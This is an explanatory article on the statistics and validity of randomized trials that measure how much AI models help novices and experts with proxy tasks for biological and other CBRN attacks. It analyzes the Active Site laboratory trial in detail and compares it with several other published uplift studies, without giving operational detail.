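# Generalizing from single-site trials of AI misuse uplift

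## What is a misuse uplift trial, and what does "single-site" leave open?

A misuse uplift trial is a randomized experiment that measures how much an AI system helps people with a task that stands in for part of an attack. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without access to the AI system, then compare how well the two groups do. Uplift is the change in performance that access causes, compared with a stated alternative such as the internet alone. It can be zero or negative.

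The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, distinguishes such controlled studies from two other ways of testing an AI model for danger, benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for the model to answer. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from the model. Neither method measures what people can do with the model that they could not have done without it, and much of the concern about misuse is about that added ability. Developers and governments therefore give weight to uplift trials when they decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs.

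Most of these trials happen once, at a single site, meaning one organization in one place, with its own recruits, staff, equipment, rules and AI set-up. The people who act on the result usually want to know about an attacker somewhere else, perhaps with a newer model. Whether a trial at one site can support conclusions about such a case is a problem that researchers in medicine, education and development economics faced long before AI researchers did.

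### How a trial works

Researchers begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, with what skills and resources, and by which steps. The Frontier Model Forum divides making a biological threat into ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification. Asking volunteers to go through those stages would be unethical, so researchers choose a proxy task, which is harmless work that requires some of the same skills and usually covers only part of the sequence.

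The largest laboratory trial so far shows the usual design. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. The control group could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who scored the work did not know which group it came from. This precaution, called blinding, keeps scorers' hopes from influencing the results. The participants knew whether they had a chatbot, which is hard to hide in any trial of this kind.

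A small invented example shows how researchers express the result. Suppose a university laboratory recruits 80 students. Of the 40 with AI access, 12 complete the task, a success rate of 30%. Of the 40 with the internet alone, 8 complete it, a rate of 20%. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, 30/20 = 1.5. The risk difference is the first rate minus the second, 10 percentage points. ("Risk" is a leftover from medicine, where the outcome is often illness or death.)

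Both figures describe the same 80 students, but they give different predictions for groups with a different success rate without AI. If 2% of a group would succeed without AI, a risk ratio of 1.5 implies that 3% would succeed with it, while a risk difference of 10 points implies 12%. If 80% would succeed without AI, the ratio implies 120%, which is impossible. At most one of the two figures can stay constant when the starting rate changes, and the trial doesn't show that either does.

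### Internal, construct and external validity

Methodologists sort the ways in which a conclusion from an experiment can be wrong into types of validity. The standard scheme comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell and his collaborators. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of their textbook on experiments, treat validity as the approximate truth of an inference. It follows that a trial is never valid or invalid as a whole, since one inference from it may be sound and another unsound. Three of their types matter most here:

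- Internal validity: whether the AI access, and nothing else, caused the difference between the groups in this trial.
- Construct validity: whether the people, task, AI access and setting in the trial represent the general ideas that researchers use to describe them, such as "novice" or "ability to carry out an attack".
- External validity: whether the causal effect holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes.

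A fourth type, statistical conclusion validity, concerns whether the groups differed by more than chance, and by how much. In the invented trial, the 95% confidence interval for the risk difference is roughly −9 to +29 points, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or some harm.

Random assignment deals with internal validity. Suppose that half of the 80 students had taken a laboratory course. Random assignment would put about equal numbers of them in each group. It would also roughly balance traits such as patience, intelligence and interest, including traits that no one recorded. Any difference in results between the groups, beyond chance error, must then come from the AI access.

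This works only while the groups stay comparable. The comparison becomes less reliable if discouraged participants drop out of one group more than the other, or if people in the control group secretly use a chatbot. Such cheating is a bigger problem here than in medicine. A practitioner interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) pointed out that patients in a drug trial's control group probably can't get the drug, whereas anyone with a browser can easily use AI.

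Even when done perfectly, random assignment determines only which recruits receive the AI, not who is recruited. Suppose the students who had taken the laboratory course succeed 30% of the time without AI and 50% with it, while the others succeed 10% of the time either way. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the average uplift is 10 percentage points, which is correct for these students. But the uplift would be 18 points in a population where nine people in ten have the training, and 2 points where one in ten has it. Laboratory training is an effect modifier here, a characteristic that changes the size of the effect. Random assignment balances it between the trial's groups, but the proportion of trained people in the trial may still differ from the proportion in other populations.

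A bigger trial would not help with this. With a hundred times as many students from the same university and the same success rates, the confidence interval would shrink to about 8 to 12 points, but the estimate would still be for the wrong population. According to Shadish and colleagues, Campbell later explained that he had coined "external validity" partly because enthusiasm for randomized experiments in the 1950s had led students to believe that randomization dealt with every threat to validity.

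Construct validity fails if the students' task was too easy or tested skills that aren't a bottleneck for attackers. The 10-point effect is then real but has little to do with attacks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, describes a well-identified effect on a badly chosen measure as "a credible answer to the wrong question." Construct validity also covers how a trial describes its participants. Calling undergraduates "novice threat actors" is already an inference, separate from whether the result would hold for a different group.

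### What a site contains

The invented trial included people with and without training, so researchers could compare them. But much else at a site is the same for everyone there. All the students worked in one building, with the same equipment, opening hours, rules about asking for help, AI models and standard for success. Because none of these varied, no comparison within the trial can show whether the 10 points depended on them.

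A case from medicine shows how much may hide in such a bundle. The opening chapter of *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) describes Endostatin, a drug that Judah Folkman's laboratory in Boston reported in the 1990s to shrink tumors. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with drug shipped from Folkman's laboratory. They succeeded after traveling to Boston to learn how to make, store and handle it, and exactly where and how to inject it. The effect was real, but it depended on conditions that the original team had supplied without knowing which of them mattered. Philosophers call such a condition a support factor, meaning a local circumstance that an intervention needs to have its effect. For example, a match needs dry leaves and oxygen to start a forest fire.

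Many things could play that role in an uplift trial. A short course in writing prompts might turn a useless chatbot into a helpful one. A well-stocked storeroom might do the same, because good advice about materials doesn't help people who can't get them. If staff answer questions freely, they may give the control group the same help that the AI gives the other participants, which would eliminate the uplift.

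Existing trials differ on many of these points at once. Hong and colleagues recruited mostly undergraduates for eight weeks of hands-on work and offered models from three companies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that tested a single AI model with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study with no laboratory work. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience took on coding tasks, typically one each. If two such trials disagree, the cause could be the recruits, the task, the models, the time allowed or some mixture, and two results are far too few to tell these apart.

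A result from one site may still hold elsewhere. If AI access helped everyone by the same amount under all conditions, one trial would be enough. Some effects are probably close to that, but a trial at a single site provides little evidence on whether its own effect is one of them.

### Four ways in which the target can differ

External validity only has meaning relative to a target population, which is the people and circumstances someone wants to draw a conclusion about, as opposed to those in the trial. The psychologist Lee Cronbach argued that generalization concerns every element of a study, which he listed as units, treatments, observations and settings. Shadish and colleagues rebuilt their definition of external validity around that list. In an uplift trial, these elements are the people, their AI access, the measured outcome and the setting.

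People differ in skill, motivation, persistence and experience with AI. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner at using AI may show little uplift but might succeed after six months of practice.

The treatment includes the model version, its safety filters, any added tools and the training participants receive. It also includes the comparison, because uplift over a search engine is a different quantity from uplift over an older chatbot or a human tutor.

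The outcome a trial measures might be the completion of one step within eight weeks, while the threat model concerns a whole chain of steps with no deadline. A modest gain on each step can add up to a large gain over the chain, or to none if a step the trial left out remains impossible.

The setting covers place, time, equipment, rules and supervision. Volunteers in a university laboratory already have materials and no reason to hide, while an attacker may have to obtain everything in secret.

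Researchers can sometimes correct for differences between the trial's participants and the target population by reweighting the results, provided the trial included enough of each relevant kind of person. Differences in setting are harder to correct for, because a single-site trial includes only one setting. Researchers can seldom do much about differences in treatment or outcome after the trial ends, so the best protection is to make both resemble the target from the start. The direction of an effect is also easier to generalize than its size. For example, if a trial finds that AI access raises novices' success rate on a task by 10 points, AI access could also help novices in many other places, but by a different amount.

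*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a sentence template that requires these particulars. For the invented trial, the completed sentence would read roughly as follows: among 80 students at one university, assignment to AI access raised completion of one laboratory task by an estimated 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9 to 29), compared with the internet alone, over the weeks of the study, and any wider claim needs further evidence. Putting "AI makes attackers 50% more likely to succeed" in that form would require changing the people, the task and the setting.

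### From one site to a wider claim

Moving from that careful sentence to the careless one requires three inferences. People often make them all at once, but each needs its own evidence.

The most modest generalization is from this site to similar recruits elsewhere, say from students in Boston to students in Toronto with the same task and the same models. Researchers can test it directly by running the trial again at another site, but they seldom do because every repeat needs new participants, staff and months of work. Ten of the 16 practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had worked on only one uplift study. More repeats would be useful because replications in the social and behavioral sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals, according to evidence cited in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

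Repeating a trial a hundred times with students would not show whether its result holds for real attackers. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they have to use stand-ins, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ from those of actual adversaries, as Paskov and colleagues note. Attackers also choose their own route, so a finding of no uplift on the one route that researchers tested does not rule out uplift on others. Yet safety decisions require an inference from recruits to attackers. In a brief on the safety thresholds that AI developers have published, the Frontier Model Forum describes testing how far access to a model would enable a malicious actor to achieve a threat scenario defined in advance. An uplift trial can help answer that question only with some argument about how the volunteers resemble the attacker. The trial could overestimate or underestimate the uplift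 to an attacker with laboratory training, who might already know what the AI would explain, or might be the only kind of person able to use its advice.

A single-site trial also leaves open whether its result will hold for later models. The political scientist Kevin Munger calls this problem "temporal validity." In *Knowledge Decays* (2019), he treats it as a form of external validity and argues that knowledge goes out of date quickly when its subject changes quickly. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse how well participants use AI for a task now with how well they would use it some years after a model's release, once they had become much better at it. The tools available to the control group change too, as search engines and other everyday tools add AI features and "the internet alone" comes to mean something different.

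The trial by Hong and colleagues, which ended in August 2025, is already dated in this respect. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined its participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong materials and method for a step, and a 2026 model recommends the right ones.

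## What did the largest laboratory trial find, and what was particular to it?

The 153-person trial by Hong and colleagues ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in one laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do in biology, organized it. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to a post that Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, wrote for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026). The team wanted to know whether AI would let people with almost no laboratory experience do hands-on work they otherwise could not.

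Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid (micropipetting), growing cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together these tasks model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. The researchers called cell culture, cloning and virus production the core sequence. Before the trial, they named completion of all three as the primary outcome, the main measure of whether AI had helped.

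Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them safety training and told them the goal of each task, but not how to reach it. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The 77 people in the AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. The 76 people in the control group had only the internet.

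### The main result

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, with a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) and a risk difference of −1.4 percentage points (−9.9 to 6.9). The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

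| Outcome | With AI | Internet alone | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (primary outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

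The primary result depends on nine people. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the organizers' summary for general readers, points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed this result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group's completion rate would have been 7.8% and the risk ratio 1.18.

Five of the nine finishers were in the control group. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the others, the rates in the table would imply only about one finisher in that group. People who managed one of the hard tasks evidently tended to manage the others too. The primary outcome therefore mostly counts an able or persistent minority, and another 153 recruits might easily include more or fewer such people.

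### Why the null result is weak evidence of no effect

The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. If AI made that much difference, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have a 90% chance of producing a statistically significant result (its power). Outside experts also overestimated success, with median forecasts of 12% for the control group and 27% for the AI group (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

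The hard tasks were much harder than the pilots had suggested. For example, the team had assumed that 58.5% of the control group would succeed at cloning, but only 18% did. When so few people succeed in either group, a trial of this size can detect only a very large difference. Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power from the control group's actual results and got about 36% for detecting an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3.

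The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. Doubling the odds raises a 6.6% success rate to about 12%, and tripling them raises it to about 17%. So if AI had raised completion from 6.6% to 12%, a trial like this one would have missed the effect almost two times out of three.

The result is more informative about very large effects. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the risk difference is 6.9 percentage points, well below the 21.6-point gain that the researchers had planned for, so a gain of that size is very unlikely for these participants using these models. The data remain compatible with a doubling of the success rate and with some reduction in it. The trial found no significant uplift on its primary outcome, but the data don't support the stronger claim that AI gave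 novices no uplift.

### Cell culture and the intermediate steps

The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture, where the success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days), with a median of three attempts compared with four.

Hong and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 128 people who met the trial's attendance standard, which for most meant coming to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But people decided whether to keep coming after they knew which group they were in. Those who stayed without a chatbot may have been more or less determined than those who stayed with one, so this comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment. The researchers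 also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, reasoning that each task measures a distinct skill. That choice is defensible, but it makes a significant result on one task more likely to occur by luck.

Since few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also measured partial progress. They divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22, and the exception was the last step of cloning. (Active Site gives the figure as 16 of 17 in its summary, a different count of steps with the same single exception.)

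The 21 out of 22 result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not separate experiments. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that starts better will tend to be ahead at every later step. The tasks aren't independent either, because the same people did all four. Using a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance. AI therefore probably gave some benefit on each task, but the evidence isn't conclusive for any of them.

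Some of the early steps are also poor measures of skill. In the cloning task, participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate. When Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined the trial's records, they found that many people in the AI group requested the correct materials but did not use them correctly. AI may have helped people start more than it helped them finish. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further might eventually finish, but the trial stopped after eight weeks, so it cannot show whether they would have.

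### The pooled estimate of 1.42

To get more information out of so few successes, the researchers combined the five tasks in a single Bayesian model. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it carries less weight than the primary analysis.

The model assigns each participant a skill level and each task a difficulty and an AI effect. It treats the five AI effects as draws from a common distribution, so the estimate for each task also uses data from the others. The estimate for a task with few successes, such as RNA quantification, moves toward the average of the rest. This sharing of data is why the estimated risk ratio for the core sequence changed from 0.79 to 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right.

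Hong and colleagues then used the model to predict the risk ratio for a "typical" task of this kind. The estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. (The upper limit matches that of the primary outcome by coincidence.) They call this estimate "out-of-sample," which could easily mislead a reader who wants to know about results in other places.

The computer simulates a new participant by drawing a skill level from the distribution estimated from the 153 real participants, and a new task by drawing from the distribution estimated from the five real tasks. It then calculates how much AI would help. Repeating this many times gives a range that allows for chance in who enrolled and which tasks the researchers picked. Everything else stays as it was in Cambridge in the summer of 2025, so the simulated participants are novices from the same pool, working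 in the same laboratory under the same rules with the same AI models.

The model has no term for differences between laboratories, and one can't be estimated from a single laboratory's data. If Active Site's equipment or rules made AI more useful than it would be elsewhere, the 1.42 estimate includes that extra benefit, and the data can't separate it out. The range from 0.74 to 2.62 is therefore probably too narrow as a prediction for another site, by an unknown amount.

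Five tasks give little information about how uplift would vary across new tasks, even in the same laboratory. The researchers tested versions of their statistical model on held-out results, and a version that treated the tasks as unrelated predicted them almost as well as the one they chose. The pooled estimates were similar across versions, but those for individual tasks differed. Hong and colleagues conclude that average uplift per task is probably modest and that their analysis excludes effects above 2.6 times. That conclusion is reasonable for similar novices using mid-2025 AI models in this laboratory, but the statistical model cannot extend it to anyone else.

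### The search for effect modifiers

Hong and colleagues also tested whether uplift varied with four factors, but only for the cell culture task, because too few people had succeeded at the other tasks. Uplift did not vary significantly with nonverbal reasoning (P = 0.90), earlier biology experience (P = 0.27), earlier experience with LLMs (P = 0.12) or the number of YouTube searches (P = 0.38).

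These tests could have missed large differences. In cell culture as a whole, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high with AI as without. The researchers estimated that each additional standard deviation of biology experience would multiply this odds ratio by 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 1.36. For someone with experience one standard deviation above average, the low end of the interval gives an odds ratio of 1.8 × 0.34, or about 0.6, which means that AI makes success less likely. The high end gives 1.8 × 1.36, or about 2.4, a bigger benefit than average. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether experience matters.

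If a trial is split equally between experienced and inexperienced people, detecting a difference between the two groups as big as the overall effect takes about four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect. Each group contains half the participants, so the variance of its estimated effect is twice that of the whole trial. The variance of the difference between the groups is the sum of their two variances, or four times that of the whole trial. With 153 participants, this trial was too small to establish an overall effect even on cell culture.

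The participants were also too alike for some comparisons. They could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and their average score on a 30-point survey of biology experience was about 5. The test for biology experience therefore compared complete beginners with people who had only slightly more experience. Even a much larger trial with the same entry rules could not show how much AI helps a trained biologist.

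Participants who used the AI models more, or who uploaded more images, did not succeed significantly more often at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. Random assignment does not solve this problem because it determined who had access to the models, not how much they used them.

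### What the laboratory held constant

Many other conditions were the same for everyone, or for everyone in the AI group, so the trial could not test whether they mattered:

- The recruits came from one metropolitan area, and 81% were undergraduates. Half were in biological fields. Those who took a nonverbal reasoning test scored about 115 on average, on a scale where the general population averages 100. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol.
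- Everyone received four hours of training in using LLMs before the random assignment. It covered general good practice, such as how to write prompts and deal with false answers, and avoided examples from the study's tasks. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.
- Participants could use the AI only during sessions, on devices that Active Site provided. The rules forbade studying at home.
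- Nobody could ask another person for help. Participants could read online forums but not post on them, and the team blocked email and messaging.
- The laboratory was fully equipped. Participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they didn't have to buy anything or set anything up.
- The tasks were separate challenges, and participants did not have to carry the product of one into the next. The researchers simplified some of them, especially cloning.
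- The team set the standard for success. After the sessions ended, but before anyone analyzing the data knew who had used AI, it lowered the threshold for virus production, because the amounts of material it had supplied limited what participants could produce.
- The AI models changed during the trial. GPT-5 became available to participants on August 7, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. Participants could switch between models freely, so the result describes a changing mixture and not any one of them.

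It is hard to tell whether most of these conditions raised or lowered the measured uplift. Supplying materials makes success more likely for everyone. If participants had needed to find their own, AI might have given its users an extra advantage, or shortages might have stopped both groups equally. The ban on outside help removed an alternative to the chatbot, which could make AI look more useful, but it also removed experts who could have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

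The AI training is perhaps the easiest of these conditions to vary, and it could matter a great deal. Participants received four hours, which is more than many people ever get but far less practice than a determined person could have in a year. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models helped them, while people in the control group became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models may have had little to offer these novices, or the novices may not have learned to use them well. The researchers could not tell which, because the trial included only one level of training.

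### The limits that the authors set

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and separated the tasks, so they warn against concluding that participants could set up a working laboratory or carry out a complete project without further expertise or resources. They also write that the trial may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk," or of what people could do with additional tools built on the models. Novices' skill with AI is also likely to change.

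The researchers are cautious about comparing the tasks because participants chose which ones to work on, had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production, and could not start some tasks until later in the trial. An apparent difference between tasks, such as AI helping with cell culture but not with cloning, could reflect any of these arrangements as well as the nature of the work.

The authors also suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognize a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. If so, AI may help experts more than it helped these participants. This is plausible, but the trial excluded experts, so it provides no direct evidence for it.

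Righetti, in his post for METR, adds that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, that of a novice doing laboratory work. He considers the result very informative and thinks it suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. But he says no one yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. They might underestimate it because people may need months to learn to use a new model well, or to build tools that make it more useful. He concludes that policymakers should not rely on trials alone.

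A commentary on the trial, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), describes a case the trial's design did not cover, in which a novice uses AI to plan an experiment and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. This would remove most of the physical difficulties that held back the participants in Cambridge. The outcome would then depend largely on the quality of the plan, which the trial did not measure separately.

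## Do trials run by other organizations agree?

Results from other organizations' trials of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats range from no detectable uplift to a tripling of participants' accuracy. Most of the trials tested written work, which needs no laboratory.

### Plans on paper

In the earliest controlled trials, people planned a biological attack in writing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists two such trials from 2024. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a summer 2023 LLM. The viability of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (P = 0.64). OpenAI ran a trial with 50 experts and 50 students, some of whom could use GPT-4. Access to the model raised the experts'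 accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran.

A year later, in May 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported a much larger effect in the safety report, called a system card, that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table comparing AI developers, summarizes the design. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

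The models had improved considerably since 2023, which might explain why Anthropic found uplift where RAND and OpenAI had not. But Anthropic also removed the safeguards, set a different task and used a different rubric. With 8 to 10 people in a group, one or two unusually able recruits could also have changed the ratio noticeably.

The largest trial makes better models a less convincing explanation. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested an unreleased model with 527 people, about 130 for each of the four kinds of weapon. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological parts had taken at least one college course in the subject but had not completed a major or minor in it. One group planned for a day without the model and revised their plans with it the next day. A second group planned without it and then stopped, and a third had it from the start. Experts rated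 the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which ones involved AI.

Before looking at the results, the researchers defined uplift as "material" if at least one measure improved by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one. Only the radiological plans met this standard. No measure met it in the biological part, even though that part had several times as many participants as Anthropic's trial, with 49 people who had the model from the start and 90 who began without it.

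A model could fail such a strict test and still provide uplift, for example by greatly helping people start a plan but doing little for people revising one. In at least one of the four domains, the comparisons for new and revised plans showed significant changes in opposite directions. The comparison for revised plans is also weaker, because nobody revised a plan without AI. If a plan improved on the second day, the cause could have been the model or four more hours of work.

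### Biologists with doctorates

Anthropic has since tested trained scientists instead of novices. In a trial reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 28 PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a laboratory procedure for a difficult virology task. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without safeguards. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

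The Mythos Preview group's procedures were significantly better than the control group's. They contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 in the Opus 4.6 group. Five runs of Mythos Preview without a human partner averaged 4.0, slightly fewer than people using the same model. But nobody in any group produced a complete procedure. The trial therefore found uplift in the quality of written procedures, though all of them would still have failed in practice.

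The same system card shows that trials are hard to compare even within one company. In an earlier trial with the same task, biologists using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than those using Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups over three, and each of the two Opus groups had only ten people. The difference could therefore come from the extra day, the recruits or luck rather than from Opus 4.6 being less helpful.

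A planning exercise that Anthropic ran twice gave similarly unstable results. Each time, PhD biologists worked with people skilled at using LLMs to devise a defense against a crop disease. Some of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and others were generalists. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, with Claude Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. With Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. All the teams had AI, so neither exercise measured uplift. With five or six teams, the order of finish is also weak evidence of whether AI makes up for specialist knowledge.

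### Questions answered at a computer

The largest effect comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology questions and coding problems. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task and 90 minutes for a typical multiple-choice question. The AI group could use several commercial models from mid-2025 with their ordinary safeguards on.

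The study's abstract describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate than the control group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% in the control group and about 17% in the AI group, so the AI group was right about 3.4 times as often, a gain of about 12 percentage points. That is still a large effect, and chance is an unlikely explanation because the interval is well above 1.

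How far the result extends to other people is less certain. The researchers randomly assigned only the 47 people who did the coding tasks. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI, which has the advantage that each person serves as their own comparison. But those ten supplied all the answers for six of the eight sets of questions. Their many answers make the estimate for these ten people more precise without providing more information about how novices differ.

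The effect also varied widely between tasks. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the average score was 5% without AI and 28% with it. On the longest task, a virology design problem, the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suggest that this removed the advantage of having an AI system to find it. However, they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this explanation is tentative.

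The best AI model working alone did better than novices who could use AI on most of the tests where the researchers compared them. The novices had a source of better answers than the ones they submitted. A trial of the same models with people who knew when to trust them might therefore have found more uplift.

### Two more laboratory trials

The pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory is the closest published counterpart to the Active Site trial in Cambridge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a task that takes about three days. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

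With groups this small, a gap of two people means very little, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time if AI made no difference (P = 0.52 by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples). The paper gives the totals after a second attempt as four of five with AI and three of five in the control group. But it describes only one additional success in the control group, which would make that total two of five.

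Staff also offered help to anyone who was stuck, which may have hidden some uplift. The researchers warned that this help makes it unclear how hard the task was. They concluded that their results were consistent with uplift and that measuring it would require a larger study.

The team's most useful finding may be that, in early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak frequently told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The problem seemed to go away with o1. Because such advice depends on the user's machine, the same AI model could be helpful in one laboratory and useless in another.

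Gupta and colleagues also list a laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift. They found no reported statistics for it. That makes three laboratory trials on record, one of which had 153 of the 171 participants.

### The trials side by side

In each trial below, the control group had the internet without AI. The results are in the units that the researchers used.

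| Trial | Participants | Task and time | AI access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | 15 teams | Written attack plan | LLMs from summer 2023 | No significant difference (P = 0.64) |
| OpenAI (2024) | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers on making a biological threat | GPT-4, including a research version | Small gains, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | 8–10 contractors per group | Written acquisition plan, up to 2 days | Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, safeguards removed | 2.53 and 1.70 times the control group's score |
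| Los Alamos pilot (2025) | 10 employees without laboratory experience | Laboratory work, about 3 days | ChatGPT o1 | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues (2026) | 153 novices | Laboratory work, 8 weeks | Mid-2025 models without safety classifiers | 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% |
| Scale AI and SecureBio (2026) | 57 novices | Questions and coding, up to 13 hours | Several mid-2025 models, safeguards on | About 17% accuracy, against 5% |
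| Anthropic (April 2026) | 28 PhD-level biologists | Written laboratory procedure, 16 hours | Opus 4.6, or Mythos Preview without safeguards | Mythos Preview group significantly better than control |
| Gupta and colleagues (July 2026) | 527 people with little training | Written attack plans, 6 hours, plus 4 to revise | One unreleased model | Material uplift for radiological plans only |

No two trials in the table differ in only one respect. For example, Anthropic's 2025 trial removed safeguards, but it also used models nearly two years newer than those in RAND's trial and tested individuals instead of teams. Each of these differences could have increased the measured uplift, so comparing the two trials doesn't isolate the effect of removing safeguards. Separating the effects would require trials that changed one feature and kept the others the same, or enough trials to estimate each feature's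 contribution statistically, and eight trials that differ in at least five ways are too few for that.

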